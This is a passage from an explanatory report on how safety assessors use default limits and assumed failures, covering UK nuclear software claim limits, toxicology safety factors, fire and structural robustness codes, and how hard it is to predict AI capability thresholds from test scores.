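The ceiling matches the point where the least demanding safety grade in IEC 61508 begins, a failure probability of 1 in 10. Anyone who claims better than that is claiming safety-grade performance, and the designer has to build and manage the system as a safety system to get credit for it. The factor of 10 is therefore a limit on what can be claimed without that work, and a particular control system may be much better or somewhat worse.

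### Claim limits in UK nuclear regulation

ONR also limits claims for safety systems themselves. Under the principles now in force (ONR, 2014), it generally accepts no common-cause claim better than one failure per 100,000 demands. ONR judges this to be the best figure that available data and methods could support for a simple system. For a complex or novel system, the limit may be one failure per 10,000 or 1,000 demands.

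The limits in ONR's more detailed guides depend on the type of system.

| System | Best claim ONR normally accepts | What could justify a better one |
|---|---|---|
| Computer-based system without a special demonstration | About 0.3 | Evidence of high-quality development, plus independent checking |
| Safety system that shares parts with a non-safety system | About 1 in 10 | A case that the sharing does no harm |
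| Any single computer-based safety system | 1 in 10,000 | Future advances in software engineering |
| Several channels of the same design | 1 in 10,000 | Exceptionally, a thorough case for up to 1 in 100,000 |

ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023) sets the figure at 0.3 for an administrative reason, so that a claim of about 1 in 10 clearly falls within the rules for special demonstration. Anyone who claims that the system works more than about two times in three has to supply evidence.

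That evidence has two parts. The developer must show that it followed a disciplined process to produce the software and tested every system function. A team independent of the supplier must then examine the finished product, preferably by different methods. If this team finds many faults, ONR also doubts the evidence about the developer's process.

How far evidence can improve a reliability claim depends on the safety class. For the lowest class, ONR initially expects a claim of 1 in 10 and will accept 1 in 100 with enough evidence. For the middle class, the figures are 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000. For the highest class, both figures are 1 in 10,000, so more evidence cannot improve the claim.

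Statistical testing can support a reliability claim. Testers draw demands at random in the proportions expected in service and return the system to the same state before each test. ONR calculates that a claim of no more than 1 failure in 10,000 demands, at 99% confidence, requires about 46,000 tests without a failure, which is consistent with the formula for clean records. ONR still wants the case for software to depend mainly on how engineers built and checked it.

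ONR's claim limits apply to a cautious figure that the operator should be 95% to 99% confident of meeting, whereas a probabilistic risk assessment normally uses best estimates. For a risk assessment, ONR may therefore accept a figure below 1 in 10,000 for the same system. About 7,000 tests without a failure are enough to support 1 in 10,000 at 50% confidence. Using best estimates avoids adding many pessimistic bounds together, though ONR allows some caution in the data where uncertainty is high, "to avoid unjustifiable optimism".

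#### Combining several claims

ONR expects operators to claim a combined failure probability no lower than about 1 in 10 for the minor control systems in one accident sequence. Otherwise, an operator could get around the limits on single systems by multiplying several weak claims. Three minor control systems, each credited with failing 1 time in 10, would together appear to reduce the risk a thousandfold. If a safety system is part of the equipment whose failure it should protect against, ONR allows no credit for it unless the operator can show that the connection does not matter.

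Designers can still meet a stricter target by combining two different kinds of system, as they did at Sizewell B, a nuclear power station in England. Its reactor protection had to fail no more than once in 10 million demands, a thousand times stricter than ONR's limit for any single computer-based system. The designers combined a primary system at 1 failure in 1,000 demands with a secondary one at 1 in 10,000. They could justify multiplying the two figures because the secondary system was simple hardware, so it was unlikely to share a software fault with the primary.

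Two computer-based systems would be harder to defend, because ONR considers it an open question how to show that two complex programs will not tend to fail on the same demands. It may accept such a pair as a special case after a full review of the technical issues and precedents and, where warranted, a third-party assessment. Otherwise it expects one of the two to be simple hardware.

These limits may soon be less explicit. The 2026 draft gives no figure in its principles on common-cause failure and programmable systems. It still requires operators to justify high claims and to use diverse systems where a single system can't be shown to be reliable enough. Consultation closed on 18 September 2026, and ONR's *Safety assessment principles consultation 2026* (2026) gives December as the target for the final version. If the figures disappear from the principles, analysts will have to get them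 from the detailed guides.

### Tenfold factors in toxicology

Toxicologists face a similar problem when they have tested a chemical on rats but must set a limit for people. They traditionally take the highest dose that caused no observed harm in the animals and divide it by 100. One factor of 10 allows for people being more sensitive than the animals, and another for some people being more sensitive than others. If the highest harmless dose in rats was 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, the limit for people would be 0.5 milligrams per kilogram. Assessors may divide by further factors, for example if the tests were short.

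Scientists at the US Food and Drug Administration proposed the hundredfold margin in 1954, when there was little data on how sensitivity differs between animals and people or from person to person. The two factors of ten that make up the margin are round numbers. Later comparisons of how animals and people process chemicals gave it some support, and assessors can now replace part of a factor with measurements for the particular chemical.

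The factors for protecting wildlife are larger and less certain. *Uncertainty and precaution in European environmental risk assessment of chemicals* (Verdonck, Van Sprang and Vanrolleghem) explains that assessors usually have only short-term laboratory results on a few species. European assessors divide the lowest relevant result by a factor of between 10 and 1,000 to predict a concentration that will probably not harm an ecosystem. The factor covers variation between laboratories and between species, as well as extrapolation from short-term to long-term effects and from the laboratory to the field. According to European guidance, such factors lack strong scientific validity but are justified as pragmatic.

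Assessors can use a smaller factor when they have better data. With long-term results for at least 10 species from at least 8 taxonomic groups, they can estimate the concentration that would affect only the most sensitive 5% of species and divide it by a factor of 1 to 5.

European assessors also use defaults for how much of a chemical escapes from a factory. Verdonck and colleagues cite a limited survey from 1998 that compared these defaults with measurements at factory sites. Some defaults were quite accurate, but others were up to 1,000 times too high, and in extreme cases up to 10,000 times. Average performance can therefore hide very large errors for particular sites.

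### Carcinogens with no safe dose

Dividing by 100 assumes that there is a dose below which the chemical does no harm. For chemicals that cause cancer by damaging DNA, regulators usually assume that no such dose exists. The EPA also makes this assumption by default when nobody knows how a chemical causes cancer. Assessors then estimate the risk at lower doses by drawing a straight line from the lowest dose with usable data down to zero.

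Suppose a dose of 10 milligrams per kilogram a day gives 10% of animals an extra tumour. The slope is 0.1/10, or 0.01 for each milligram per kilogram a day, so a person who receives 0.001 milligrams per kilogram a day has an estimated extra risk of 1 in 100,000. No practical study could detect a risk this small, for the same reason that Hansson's five extra lung cancers would go unnoticed.

The assumption has a biological rationale, since a single mutation can contribute to cancer, but no direct evidence supports it at such low doses. It is precautionary because, if a threshold does exist, doses below it carry no risk. Evidence about how a chemical causes cancer can overturn the assumption. In 2001, for example, the agency concluded that chloroform causes tumours only at doses high enough to kill cells and make the tissue regrow, so it based its limit on preventing that damage.

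### Limits for untested chemicals

If nobody has tested a chemical, assessors have no animal dose to divide by 100. They can use the chemical's structure to assign it a daily exposure that is unlikely to be harmful, called the threshold of toxicological concern, instead of treating the chemical as harmless.

Assessors first use a decision tree to place the chemical in one of three classes. Class I contains simple structures that the body readily breaks down into harmless products, and Class III contains structures that suggest significant toxicity or give no reason to presume safety. The limits come from a 1996 collection of animal results for 613 chemicals. Within each class, the 5th percentile of the highest doses that had no effect is a dose that would have been safe for about 95% of the chemicals. The limit for the class is this dose divided by the usual factor of 100 and multiplied by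 a body weight of 60 kilograms.

| Class | 5th-percentile dose (mg per kg a day) | Limit per person (micrograms a day) |
|---|---|---|
| I | 3.0 | 1,800 |
| II | 0.91 | 540 |
| III | 0.15 | 90 |

For Class III, the limit is 0.15/100 × 60 = 0.09 milligrams, or 90 micrograms, a day. A chemical whose structure suggests it could damage DNA gets a much lower limit, 0.15 micrograms a day. The method does not apply to some groups, including metals and dioxin-like chemicals, because the collection does not represent them or they are unusually potent. Results from tests on the chemical itself replace the class value.

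Hansson and Rudén's risk-neutral default would use the average of the class instead of its toxic end.

### Which values rest on evidence

The threshold of toxicological concern has the best empirical basis of these defaults. Anyone can inspect the 613 results, recalculate the percentile and consider whether a new chemical belongs in the class. The division by 100 has weaker support, but later comparisons with data have not refuted it.

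Beta factors are partly empirical. Plants record common-cause failures, but the scoring table that converts a system's description into a percentage relies on judgement. THERP's dependence formulas are similar. The wildlife factors and ONR's figure of 1 in 100,000 come from expert agreement, as their publishers acknowledge. The ceiling of 10 for control systems and the figure of 0.3 for computers are mostly convenient boundaries between sets of rules. The minimums for joint human error have the weakest basis, because they differ by a factor of 100 and nobody has good data to choose between them.

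A default value can be useful even when little data supports it. ONR's limit of 1 in 10,000 for software is close to the lowest failure probability that a large testing programme can demonstrate, so a stricter claim would usually depend on an argument that testing could not check. Each default is most cautious in the part of the range where a mistake would be hardest to discover.

A standard value or limit is also justified by the record of a particular class of systems, and it loses most of that justification when an assessor applies it outside the class. The record may also cover only some kinds of failure. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) reports that no accident of a modern aircraft has resulted from a failure to verify that its software met the specification. The accidents it discusses came from earlier steps, such as not anticipating a hazard. In the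 737 MAX crashes, for example, developers had not dealt with the consequences of a single faulty sensor. A limit derived from well-verified code would not have protected against that mistake. The paper also points out that engineers lack comparable knowledge of how a machine-learned system operates in any particular instance.

### Do caps discourage better analysis?

A developer who spends a year reducing a system's risk of failure from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 may get no credit for it under a claim limit, and so has less reason to do the work or even measure the result. Verdonck and colleagues similarly complain that fixed factors and worst-case assumptions in chemical assessment do not encourage further research. Research can even strengthen the case for a stricter limit. When European assessors studied zinc, a large data set allowed them to use the 5% method, but some results showed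 effects below the calculated threshold, which became an argument for a factor greater than 1.

Nuclear analysts have a similar objection to minimum joint probabilities for human error. If many combinations of errors have the same minimum, the model can rank them wrongly, and the minimum doesn't show which procedure or alarm to improve. A research report for ONR recommends guidance on modelling digital systems in more detail, partly to reduce this kind of conservatism.

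The usual reply is that most caps can be relaxed with more evidence. A wildlife factor of 1,000 can fall to 5 or less with enough data, although zinc is an exception, and an operator can claim ten times better reliability for a low-class computer system by supplying the evidence ONR asks for. Without a cap, the easiest way to get a lower risk estimate is often to make a more optimistic assumption, which a regulator may be unable to tell apart from a real improvement.

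Caps also encourage designers to focus on work that is more likely to reduce the risk. In the two-channel example, making the separate failures ten times rarer would barely change the total, but reducing *β* from 5% to 1% would make the system fail less than a quarter as often. A designer who can't claim a failure probability below 1 in 10,000 for one program has a reason to add a second system that works differently, as at Sizewell B.

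This reply is convincing for limits that come with a description of the evidence that would change them, but much less so for a minimum joint probability with no stated basis, because an analyst can't know what evidence would count against it. An assessor who uses such a minimum should also run the model without it, and report both results if they would lead to different decisions.

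## Assume the failure and test the design: fire and structural codes

A claim limit reduces the credit that a designer can take for a reliable system. Some codes for buildings and aircraft give no credit at all. They require the designer to assume that the system has failed, work out the consequences, and change the design if those are unacceptable. This test, called a robustness scenario, doesn't need a probability of failure because the failure is assumed.

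The Australian Building Codes Board's *Fire Safety Verification Method Standard* (2022) requires fire engineers to assume, for each room, that a fire beside the main escape route stops everyone from leaving that way. They need not calculate how the fire burns. Two routes count as alternatives only if they stay separate all the way to the final exit, because one fire could otherwise block both.

### Removing each safeguard in turn

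The US National Fire Protection Association's *Life Safety Code* (NFPA 101) applies the same idea to fire protection systems. Consulting-Specifying Engineer's *Passive fire protection offers safety measures* explains that US codes avoid relying on any single safeguard. Engineers who design by calculation check this with Design Fire Scenario 8, in which a fire starts in ordinary combustible material and one protection system is assumed to do nothing. They then repeat the analysis for each of the other systems. A building with sprinklers, smoke alarms and fire-resisting corridor walls needs three analyses, each assuming that one of these fails and the other two work.

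A note in the code's annex allows that a building may not fully meet its safety goals when a key system is unavailable. Koffel's *A Consequence Analysis Approach to Evaluating Balanced Fire Protection* explains that the engineer should still evaluate the consequences. Scenario 8 can therefore end with a description of the damage rather than a pass or fail.

One of Koffel's four examples of sprinkler failure is in a high-rise office building. Because the building has sprinklers, US codes let the designer leave out much of the other protection. The storage room where the fire starts has no fire-rated walls, people may have to walk up to 300 feet (91 metres) to an exit, and the ventilation shafts need no smoke dampers. The only manual alarm point may be near the control panel. The stairway doors are locked from the stair side until the alarm sounds or someone at the fire command centre releases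 them, so people who enter a smoky stairway may be unable to get back onto another floor.

If the sprinklers fail, the occupants therefore lose other protection as well. Koffel wrote the paper for makers of fire-rated glass, who benefit when codes rely less on sprinklers, and describes it as an analysis of consequences, not a complete risk analysis. But the example shows that a robustness scenario can identify this additional loss, which a reliability figure for the sprinklers would not.

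### The fire in the test

The result also depends on the fire the engineer assumes. New Zealand's building ministry, MBIE, prescribes these "design fires" in C/VM2, whose second edition took effect in July 2025. They are meant to be the worst credible fires, and their growth rate depends on the building's use.

| Building use | Heat output after *t* seconds (kW) | Time to reach 1,000 kW | Output after two minutes |
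|---|---|---|---|
| Car park without stacking | 0.0117*t*<sup>2</sup> | 292 seconds | 168 kW |
| Most buildings | 0.0469*t*<sup>2</sup> | 146 seconds | 675 kW |
| Storage 3 to 5 metres high | 0.188*t*<sup>2</sup> | 73 seconds | 2,707 kW |
| Storage 6 metres high | 0.00068*t*<sup>3</sup> × 6 | 63 seconds | 7,050 kW |

The last formula applies to any storage above 5 metres, with the storage height replacing the 6. An engineer who used the standard formula for a warehouse with 6-metre racks would underestimate the size of the fire at two minutes by a factor of about ten.

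The engineer must also assume flashover once the smoke layer averages 500 °C. If there is enough air, the modelled fire then reaches its maximum, 20,000 kW in most buildings, within 15 seconds. After flashover, each kilogram of fuel in the model produces ten times as much carbon monoxide and twice as much soot as before. MBIE chose the 15 seconds partly from experiments and partly to suit what existing fire models can calculate. The rules thus assume a sudden failure at a fixed temperature and require the engineer to design for the conditions that follow.

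### An escape-time example

Engineers test most designs by comparing the time available, from ignition until conditions become unsafe, with the time needed, from ignition until everyone is out. The time needed is the sum of the time to detect the fire, the time to warn people, their delay before moving, and the time they spend walking or queuing to get out.

Suppose smoke makes a hall unsafe after 300 seconds. The alarm detects the fire after 40 seconds and warns people 20 seconds later. They take another 40 seconds to start moving and 80 to get out, so they need 180 seconds in total and have 120 to spare. If the alarm fails, people don't notice the smoke until 220 seconds have passed, and they need 220 + 40 + 80 = 340 seconds in total. The last of them get out 40 seconds too late, so the design fails the robustness check.

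| Test | Time available | Time needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything works | 300 s | 180 s | Passes by 120 s |
| Alarm has failed | 300 s | 340 s | Fails by 40 s |
| Alarm has failed, but the hall has a second exit | 300 s | 290 s | Passes by 10 s |

Because the test assumes that the alarm has failed, nobody has to estimate whether it fails once in 100 fires or once in 10,000. A more reliable alarm would not help the design pass, so the designer has to add something that works without an alarm, such as a second exit that cuts the walking time from 80 seconds to 30.

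The test might never apply to this hall in New Zealand, though. MBIE exempts fire alarms and sprinklers installed to a recognised national or international standard because it considers them reliable enough. Engineers must assume the failure of systems such as smoke-extraction fans, fire doors and other features with a mechanical or electronic part that has to operate during the fire. The test also applies only if the failure could endanger more than 150 people, or more than 50 where people sleep, or more than 20 where they are in care, in detention or in an early childhood centre.

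These exemptions reintroduce probability. MBIE says the check covers a failure that is "statistically probable", but doesn't say how probable that is. For an exempt system, the default is based on a committee's general view of its reliability instead of an assumed failure.

### Whether to relax the criteria

A fire and a failed safeguard together are rarer than a fire alone. When New Zealand was developing its rules, *Design Fire Scenarios* (2009), a discussion paper for the working group, asked whether the robustness check should therefore be easier to pass. The group could use a milder fire, less strict criteria for safe conditions, or both.

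The paper noted that NFPA's Scenario 8 already used only a "typical" fire, less severe than the main fire proposed for New Zealand. For the criteria, it suggested either removing the safety margin between the two escape times or ignoring visibility. Poor visibility does not injure people directly, but it can delay or prevent their escape, and longer exposure to smoke and heat worsens injuries.

In the code, MBIE kept the severe fire and relaxed the criteria. The usual test sets limits for heat exposure, visibility and the dose of toxic gas, which MBIE calculates from carbon monoxide, carbon dioxide and lack of oxygen. When a system is assumed to have failed, only the gas limit applies. This is more lenient than the option in the 2009 paper, which would have kept the heat limit.

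The change can determine whether a design passes, because a fire generally exceeds the visibility limit first. Suppose visibility in the hall becomes too poor after 300 seconds, but the gas dose reaches its limit only after 420. If the alarm were not exempt, the original design would now pass by 80 seconds, although people would spend the last 40 seconds of the evacuation in smoke too thick to see through properly. The assumed travel time may also be too short, since people walk more slowly when they can't see.

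The relaxation matters less in sprinklered spaces that hold no more than 1,000 people, where engineers usually check only the gas dose anyway. In some sprinklered buildings where people sleep and there is only one escape stair, MBIE also requires that people can see at least 5 metres in the stair throughout the evacuation, but engineers check this assuming every system works.

The 2009 paper treated sprinkler failure separately. Engineers would calculate how long the structure had to withstand a fire with no sprinklers, but with a median amount of fuel instead of one near the top of the range. The present code makes a similar compromise. The structural calculation assumes that the sprinklers do not stop the fire, but the engineer can usually halve the assumed fuel if the building has them. For an office, that means 400 megajoules per square metre of floor instead of 800.

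### Making a sudden failure visible

This reduction doesn't apply to structures that cannot be relied on to deform without collapsing after flashover. For these, the engineer must use the full 800 megajoules even with sprinklers, and 1,000 without them. MBIE explains that the extra margin is needed because real fires burn unevenly. A structure that can bend can tolerate a fire that is hotter in one place than the calculation predicts, while a brittle one may collapse suddenly.

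The Australian rulebook addresses sudden collapse more directly, in a scenario called "unexpected catastrophic failure". The engineer imagines that the fire removes each critical part of the structure, one at a time, and has to show that the loss is unlikely to bring down a large share of the building. If one part supports a significant portion of the structure, the engineer does a risk assessment and either strengthens that part or protects it from the fire.

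The scenario also asks for ductility, the ability of a material or structure to stretch and bend before it breaks. ABCB's *Design scenario (UF)*, the 2019 version, gives the reason most clearly. It asks designers to consider ductility so that visual warning signs "occur prior to collapse". A sagging floor gives firefighters a reason to leave. The designer doesn't need to predict when the floor will fail, because the design adds a warning that might otherwise be missing. The warning helps only if somebody can see the floor and has enough time to get out.

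Designers must use their own judgement for much of this, including how much of the structure a part must carry before it needs a risk assessment. The term "unlikely" also has no numerical definition. Australia's building code sets no specific safety target for fire, so in practice engineers compare the design with a similar building that follows the ordinary prescriptive rules.

The edition of Australia's National Construction Code that applies depends on the state or territory. *NCC 2025 Is Live. What It Means for the Products You Specify* (2026), a guide by the marketing firm The Arc Agency, reports that the 2025 code came out on 1 May 2026. Victoria and Tasmania adopted it that day, while New South Wales, Queensland and South Australia will follow in May 2027 and the Northern Territory is keeping the 2022 code. The Housing Industry Association's *Changes to NCC 2025 Assessment Methods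 for Performance Solutions* says that, under the new code, expert judgement will no longer be enough to show that a non-standard design complies for certain building elements and materials. The association expects this change to take effect a year after the code's adoption.

### Ronan Point and the missing column

Structural engineers began designing for assumed failures after a collapse in London. On 16 May 1968, a gas explosion blew out some of the load-bearing walls of Ronan Point, a 22-storey block of flats that had opened two months earlier. An entire corner of the building fell, killing four people and injuring 17. The block was made of prefabricated concrete panels and was poorly designed and built. An explosion that might have wrecked only one flat also destroyed flats above and below it, and Britain changed its building regulations as a result.

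A lorry, a bomb or a bad weld can remove a wall or column just as a gas explosion can, so estimating the probability of gas explosions would not have solved the problem. The Eurocodes, Europe's common structural standards, therefore deal with failure from an "unspecified cause". Infoacier's *Steel Buildings in Europe* quotes three options from the first-generation code: designers can strengthen the parts that hold up the structure, make sure the building survives the loss of one part, or follow set rules for construction details.

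The set rules mostly require engineers to tie the building together. For example, the joints between lengths of column should be able to carry a tension equal to the largest load that any one storey puts on the column. Infoacier considers this requirement easy to meet because joints stiff enough for construction are usually strong enough.

The engineer tests whether the building survives the loss of a part by deleting one column from the model and checking how much floor would fall. The first-generation Eurocode suggests a limit of 15% of the floor area or 100 square metres, whichever is smaller, on each of two adjacent storeys.

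Suppose each floor measures 24 by 24 metres, or 576 square metres, with columns every 8 metres. The limit is then about 86 square metres. Each square between columns has an area of 64 square metres. If the beams can't span the gap left by a missing column, losing a corner column brings down one square, which is within the limit. Losing an edge column brings down two squares, or 128 square metres, and an interior column four, or 256. The design fails the test for 12 of its 16 columns. The engineer can make the beams strong enough to span the gaps or treat those 12 columns as key elements.

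A key element is a part that the building needs to stay standing, so the engineer designs it not to fail. The Eurocode recommends designing it for a load of 34 kilonewtons per square metre, which is about a third of atmospheric pressure and roughly 17 times the load commonly allowed for people and furniture on the floor of a home. Engineers usually trace the figure to estimates of the pressure in the gas explosion at Ronan Point. One accident thus supplied the default load for causes that nobody has identified, including ones that don't involve gas.

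The default sets the pressure, but the total force also depends on the area the pressure acts on. A column 0.3 metres wide and 3 metres tall has a face of 0.9 square metres, so the force on it is about 31 kilonewtons. If a strip of wall 1.5 metres wide stays attached to the column during the explosion, the area is 4.5 square metres and the force is 153 kilonewtons. Infosteel's *Steel Buildings in Europe* calls the choice of this width "very subjective". An engineer who wanted a cheaper column could assume that the wall would break away.

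Engineers also disagree about when to use each method. Tur, Tur and colleagues (2020) present key-element checks as a strategy for accidents that designers can identify, and recommend analysing the damaged structure when they can't. This distinction makes sense for a poorly understood failure, because analysing the structure without the column requires no assumption about what destroyed it, whereas designing the column for 34 kilonewtons per square metre protects it only against loads up to that level.

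BSI's *Eurocode 1 — Actions on structures* (2025) moves the general strategies for robustness to another Eurocode, EN 1990, and calls key elements "key members". It lets each country make its own choices in the clause on key members and does not cover the detonation of high explosives. In the UK, the first-generation text remains the normal standard until 30 March 2028. An engineer who uses the 34-kilonewton figure should therefore check which edition and national rules apply.

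### Aviation's single-failure rule

Certification rules for large passenger aircraft set a target of less than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours. They also require designers to assume that any single failure will happen, however improbable it is, and to ensure that the results would not be catastrophic.

Suppose a manufacturer claims that a valve fails once in 10 billion hours and that its failure would crash the aircraft. That rate is a tenth of the maximum the probability target allows, but the design still breaks the single-failure rule. The manufacturer could instead use two valves, either of which can keep the aircraft flying. If each fails once in 100,000 hours and they fail independently, the chance that both fail in a given hour is also 1 in 10 billion.

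The two designs are equally safe by calculation, but engineers would need about 30 billion hours of testing without a failure to support the claim for the single valve with 95% confidence, compared with 300,000 hours for each valve in the pair. The single-failure rule therefore replaces a number that nobody could check with two that engineers can test, though they also need other evidence that the valves fail independently.

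The single-failure rule depends on identifying which failures are catastrophic, even though it doesn't require an estimate of how often they occur. In the 737 MAX crashes, one faulty sensor caused the flight-control software to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly. The designers had expected pilots to recognise and correct this quickly, so they had not classed the failure as catastrophic, and the rule did not stop them from relying on one sensor.

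### What an assumed failure requires

An assessor who assumes a failure still needs a list of parts that can fail and a model of the consequences. Both are usually available for a building. Engineers can count the columns, and they understand beams well enough to calculate what happens when a beam loses a supporting column, whatever the cause. Not needing to know the cause is the method's main attraction for poorly understood failures, but it helps only if the consequences are understood.

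The assessor also has to decide what "failed" means. Koffel, citing a guide from the Society of Fire Protection Engineers, distinguishes a system that is out of service from one that operates but does not perform as intended. Most fire checks treat a failed system as if it were absent, but a part can do more harm by acting wrongly than by doing nothing, as the 737 MAX sensor did. Even a safeguard that works can cause damage. Koffel points out that sprinkler water can crack hot glass, so it may break a glass partition meant to hold back smoke.

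Without a probability, a designer also can't tell whether a second exit is worth its cost. Under the Australian rules, ABCB may accept that some people would be exposed to unsafe conditions if the failure of a single system is improbable and more backup would be impractical. To use this exception, the designer needs at least a rough idea of the probability, which the method was supposed to make unnecessary.

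Assumed failures are partly a substitute for a risk analysis that regulators would prefer to have. ABCB says that a comprehensive probabilistic risk assessment would ideally have been used to judge the design, but its rulebook does not include the tools and data for one. The Eurocodes also require a risk assessment for buildings in the class where failure would have the most serious consequences.

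### Failures with a shared cause

Testing one failure at a time keeps the work manageable. A building with ten safety systems has ten single failures to test, but 45 possible pairs and 120 groups of three. But a design can pass every single-failure test and still be unsafe if two systems fail together.

Suppose a shopping hall has smoke fans and fire doors, and people need 200 seconds to leave. They have 300 seconds if both systems work, 240 if the fans fail, and 230 if the doors stay open, so the hall passes a robustness check that tests one failure at a time. If a fault in a shared control panel disables both systems, people have only 150 seconds and would be trapped.

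MBIE requires engineers to consider several failures together only if they have "a single common cause". This would cover the control panel if the engineer has noticed the connection, but not a shared cause that nobody knows about. A test that removes one system at a time has no equivalent of beta factors, which reserve part of a system's failure probability for unidentified shared causes. An assessor who suspects such a cause can remove the fans and the doors together, though the code does not require it.

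In one Australian scenario, the engineer checks whether a burning building could damage its neighbours if the sprinklers fail, the fire brigade arrives late or the structure's fire protection fails early, separately and together. The engineer must also assign a probability to each, because a design that had to survive every combination might be impossible to build.

### Evidence that the method works

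The case for designing buildings to survive an assumed failure rests more on engineering logic than on accident statistics. A fair comparison would need many similar buildings that suffered similar damage, some built to robustness rules and some not. Such accidents are rare, and the buildings differ in many other ways. Ronan Point shows how far a collapse can spread when a building can't withstand the loss of a wall, but it was also badly built, so we can't tell from it how much a robustness rule alone would have helped.

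The safety record of passenger aircraft is consistent with the single-failure rule being useful, but training, maintenance and air traffic control also improved during the same decades.

A robustness rule also has no effect on a building until someone applies it. In 2017, safety checks on the Ledbury Estate in south London, built between 1968 and 1970, found that its tower blocks had never received the strengthening required after Ronan Point.

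## Judge whether an AI system could cross a threshold without warning

A fire engineer who assumes that the sprinklers have failed can still calculate how the fire will grow. Developers of AI systems can rarely do the same, because they train a model on huge amounts of data and then test what it can do, rather than building its abilities part by part. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that this leaves developers without a complete blueprint of how the model works.

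Some developers have therefore set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which their rules require stronger safeguards. One might be the ability to carry out a serious cyberattack unaided. A threshold protects people only if somebody notices a model approaching it, so an assessor needs to know whether the available tests would give any warning.

### Why a test score can jump

A test score can jump because the model has changed, because the tester measures success differently, or because the same model is running in a different set-up. Any of these can move a system past a threshold defined by test results.

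The test set-up alone can make a large difference to a model's score. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark, or standard set of test tasks, made up of small turn-based games without instructions, all of which people can solve. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for OpenAI's newest model on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%. The difference came mainly from the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations.

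| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

All twelve results are for one model. If a rule required extra safeguards above 50%, a tester using the Standard harness at medium effort would have reported that the model was safely below it. The 99.9% run cost about $18,800 and the 62.7% run about $26,100, so price would not have kept users away from the stronger set-up.

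Comparing scores from different set-ups can also exaggerate a change in the model. Widely repeated news reports compared the 99.9% with 7.8% for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, which corrects the site's own coverage, explains that Sol's score came from the Standard harness. On that harness, the newer model scored 62.7%, which is still a very large jump from 7.8%.

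A benchmark can also hide a real change in the model. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* describes two versions of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The early version was about as good at hacking tasks as GPT-5.5, but the April 2026 version was much better at developing exploits, which are programs that use security flaws. Both models scored close to the maximum on many of the benchmarks that people first used to compare them, so the gap hardly showed. Some testers had also used only the early version. An assessor should therefore record the exact version and set-up next to every score.

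### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers have argued since 2022 about whether abilities appear suddenly as models grow. Wei and colleagues (2022) described tasks on which smaller language models did no better than chance while larger ones succeeded, and called such abilities emergent. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) separates this claim of sharp improvement from two other claims about emergence, that models acquire abilities nobody trained them for and that they form internal models of the world. Sharp improvement is the main concern for a threshold, but people may also not think to test for an ability they didn't train for.

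Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied that the apparent jump often depends on the metric. Suppose a task has a ten-digit answer and the tester counts only fully correct answers. A model that gets each digit right 70% of the time gets the whole answer right about 3% of the time. At 80% per digit the score is 11%, at 90% it is 35%, and at 99% it is 90%. The model improves steadily, but its score stays near zero for a long time and then rises sharply.

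This explains the jump, but the danger can still arrive abruptly, because a cyberattack that needs ten successful steps in a row behaves like the ten-digit answer. The finer metric can give early warning, since a tester who measured success per step would see 80% while nearly nine attacks in ten were still failing.

*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), a review of attempts to predict large models from small ones, concludes that choosing a better metric can reduce irregular patterns but not eliminate them.

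Some of the remaining suddenness comes from chance during training. Each training run starts from random values, set by a number called a seed. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes models that learned addition and then had to apply it to longer numbers. At many model sizes, the runs tended to do either well or poorly, with few in between. The researchers could produce a smooth curve or a sudden jump from the same experiment by choosing different seeds.

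The point in training at which a model learns a task also varies. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied five sizes of Pythia, a family of small public research models, with ten training runs per size, each using a different random seed. On a task that required repeating an earlier sequence, the probability of the right answer stayed very low and then jumped between one saved copy of the model and the next. Larger models learned the task earlier on average. All ten runs learned it at the two largest sizes, but some runs at smaller sizes never did.

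Baherwani and colleagues also found that the leap coincided with the model learning which earlier words to attend to. When they copied these attention patterns into the last saved copy before the leap, that copy could also do most of the task. A model can therefore be one small internal change away from an ability it shows almost no sign of having. The largest model had only 410 million adjustable values, far fewer than leading systems have, so the experiment shows that this can happen but not how often it happens in those systems.

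### Predictions from smaller models

Developers can predict quite accurately how well a larger model will guess the next word, because the error falls smoothly as the model and its training data grow. Predicting a particular ability from that error is harder. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 (39%) improved along a predictable curve.

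The other 28 tasks included some on which larger models did worse, and others on which scores were noisy, showed no trend, or rose and then fell. The 39% is therefore a success rate for one kind of prediction, and does not mean that 61% of abilities arrive abruptly. That rate also depends on the experiment. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that two research groups had both used, and found clearly different trends on at least three. In one group's results, scores on a test of common sense rose and fell as models grew, while in the other's they followed a clean curve. Lourie and colleagues accept that better techniques may make such predictions more reliable.

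It helps to keep the training data the same. *Small-Scale Experiments* reports that next-word error then matches ability closely, even when the model's size and design change. But a developer who changes the data for a new model can no longer rely on this match.

Researchers can also make an ability appear earlier by fine-tuning small models, which means giving them extra training on the relevant task. The ability then shows up in weaker models than it otherwise would. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, Snell and colleagues used this shift to predict whether an ability would emerge in models trained with up to four times as much computation. If the computation used to train the largest models doubles every nine months, a rate that forecasters have often used, a factor of four would give about 18 months of warning.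 Better training methods would shorten that, and researchers must already know which ability to look for.

### Predictions from past trends

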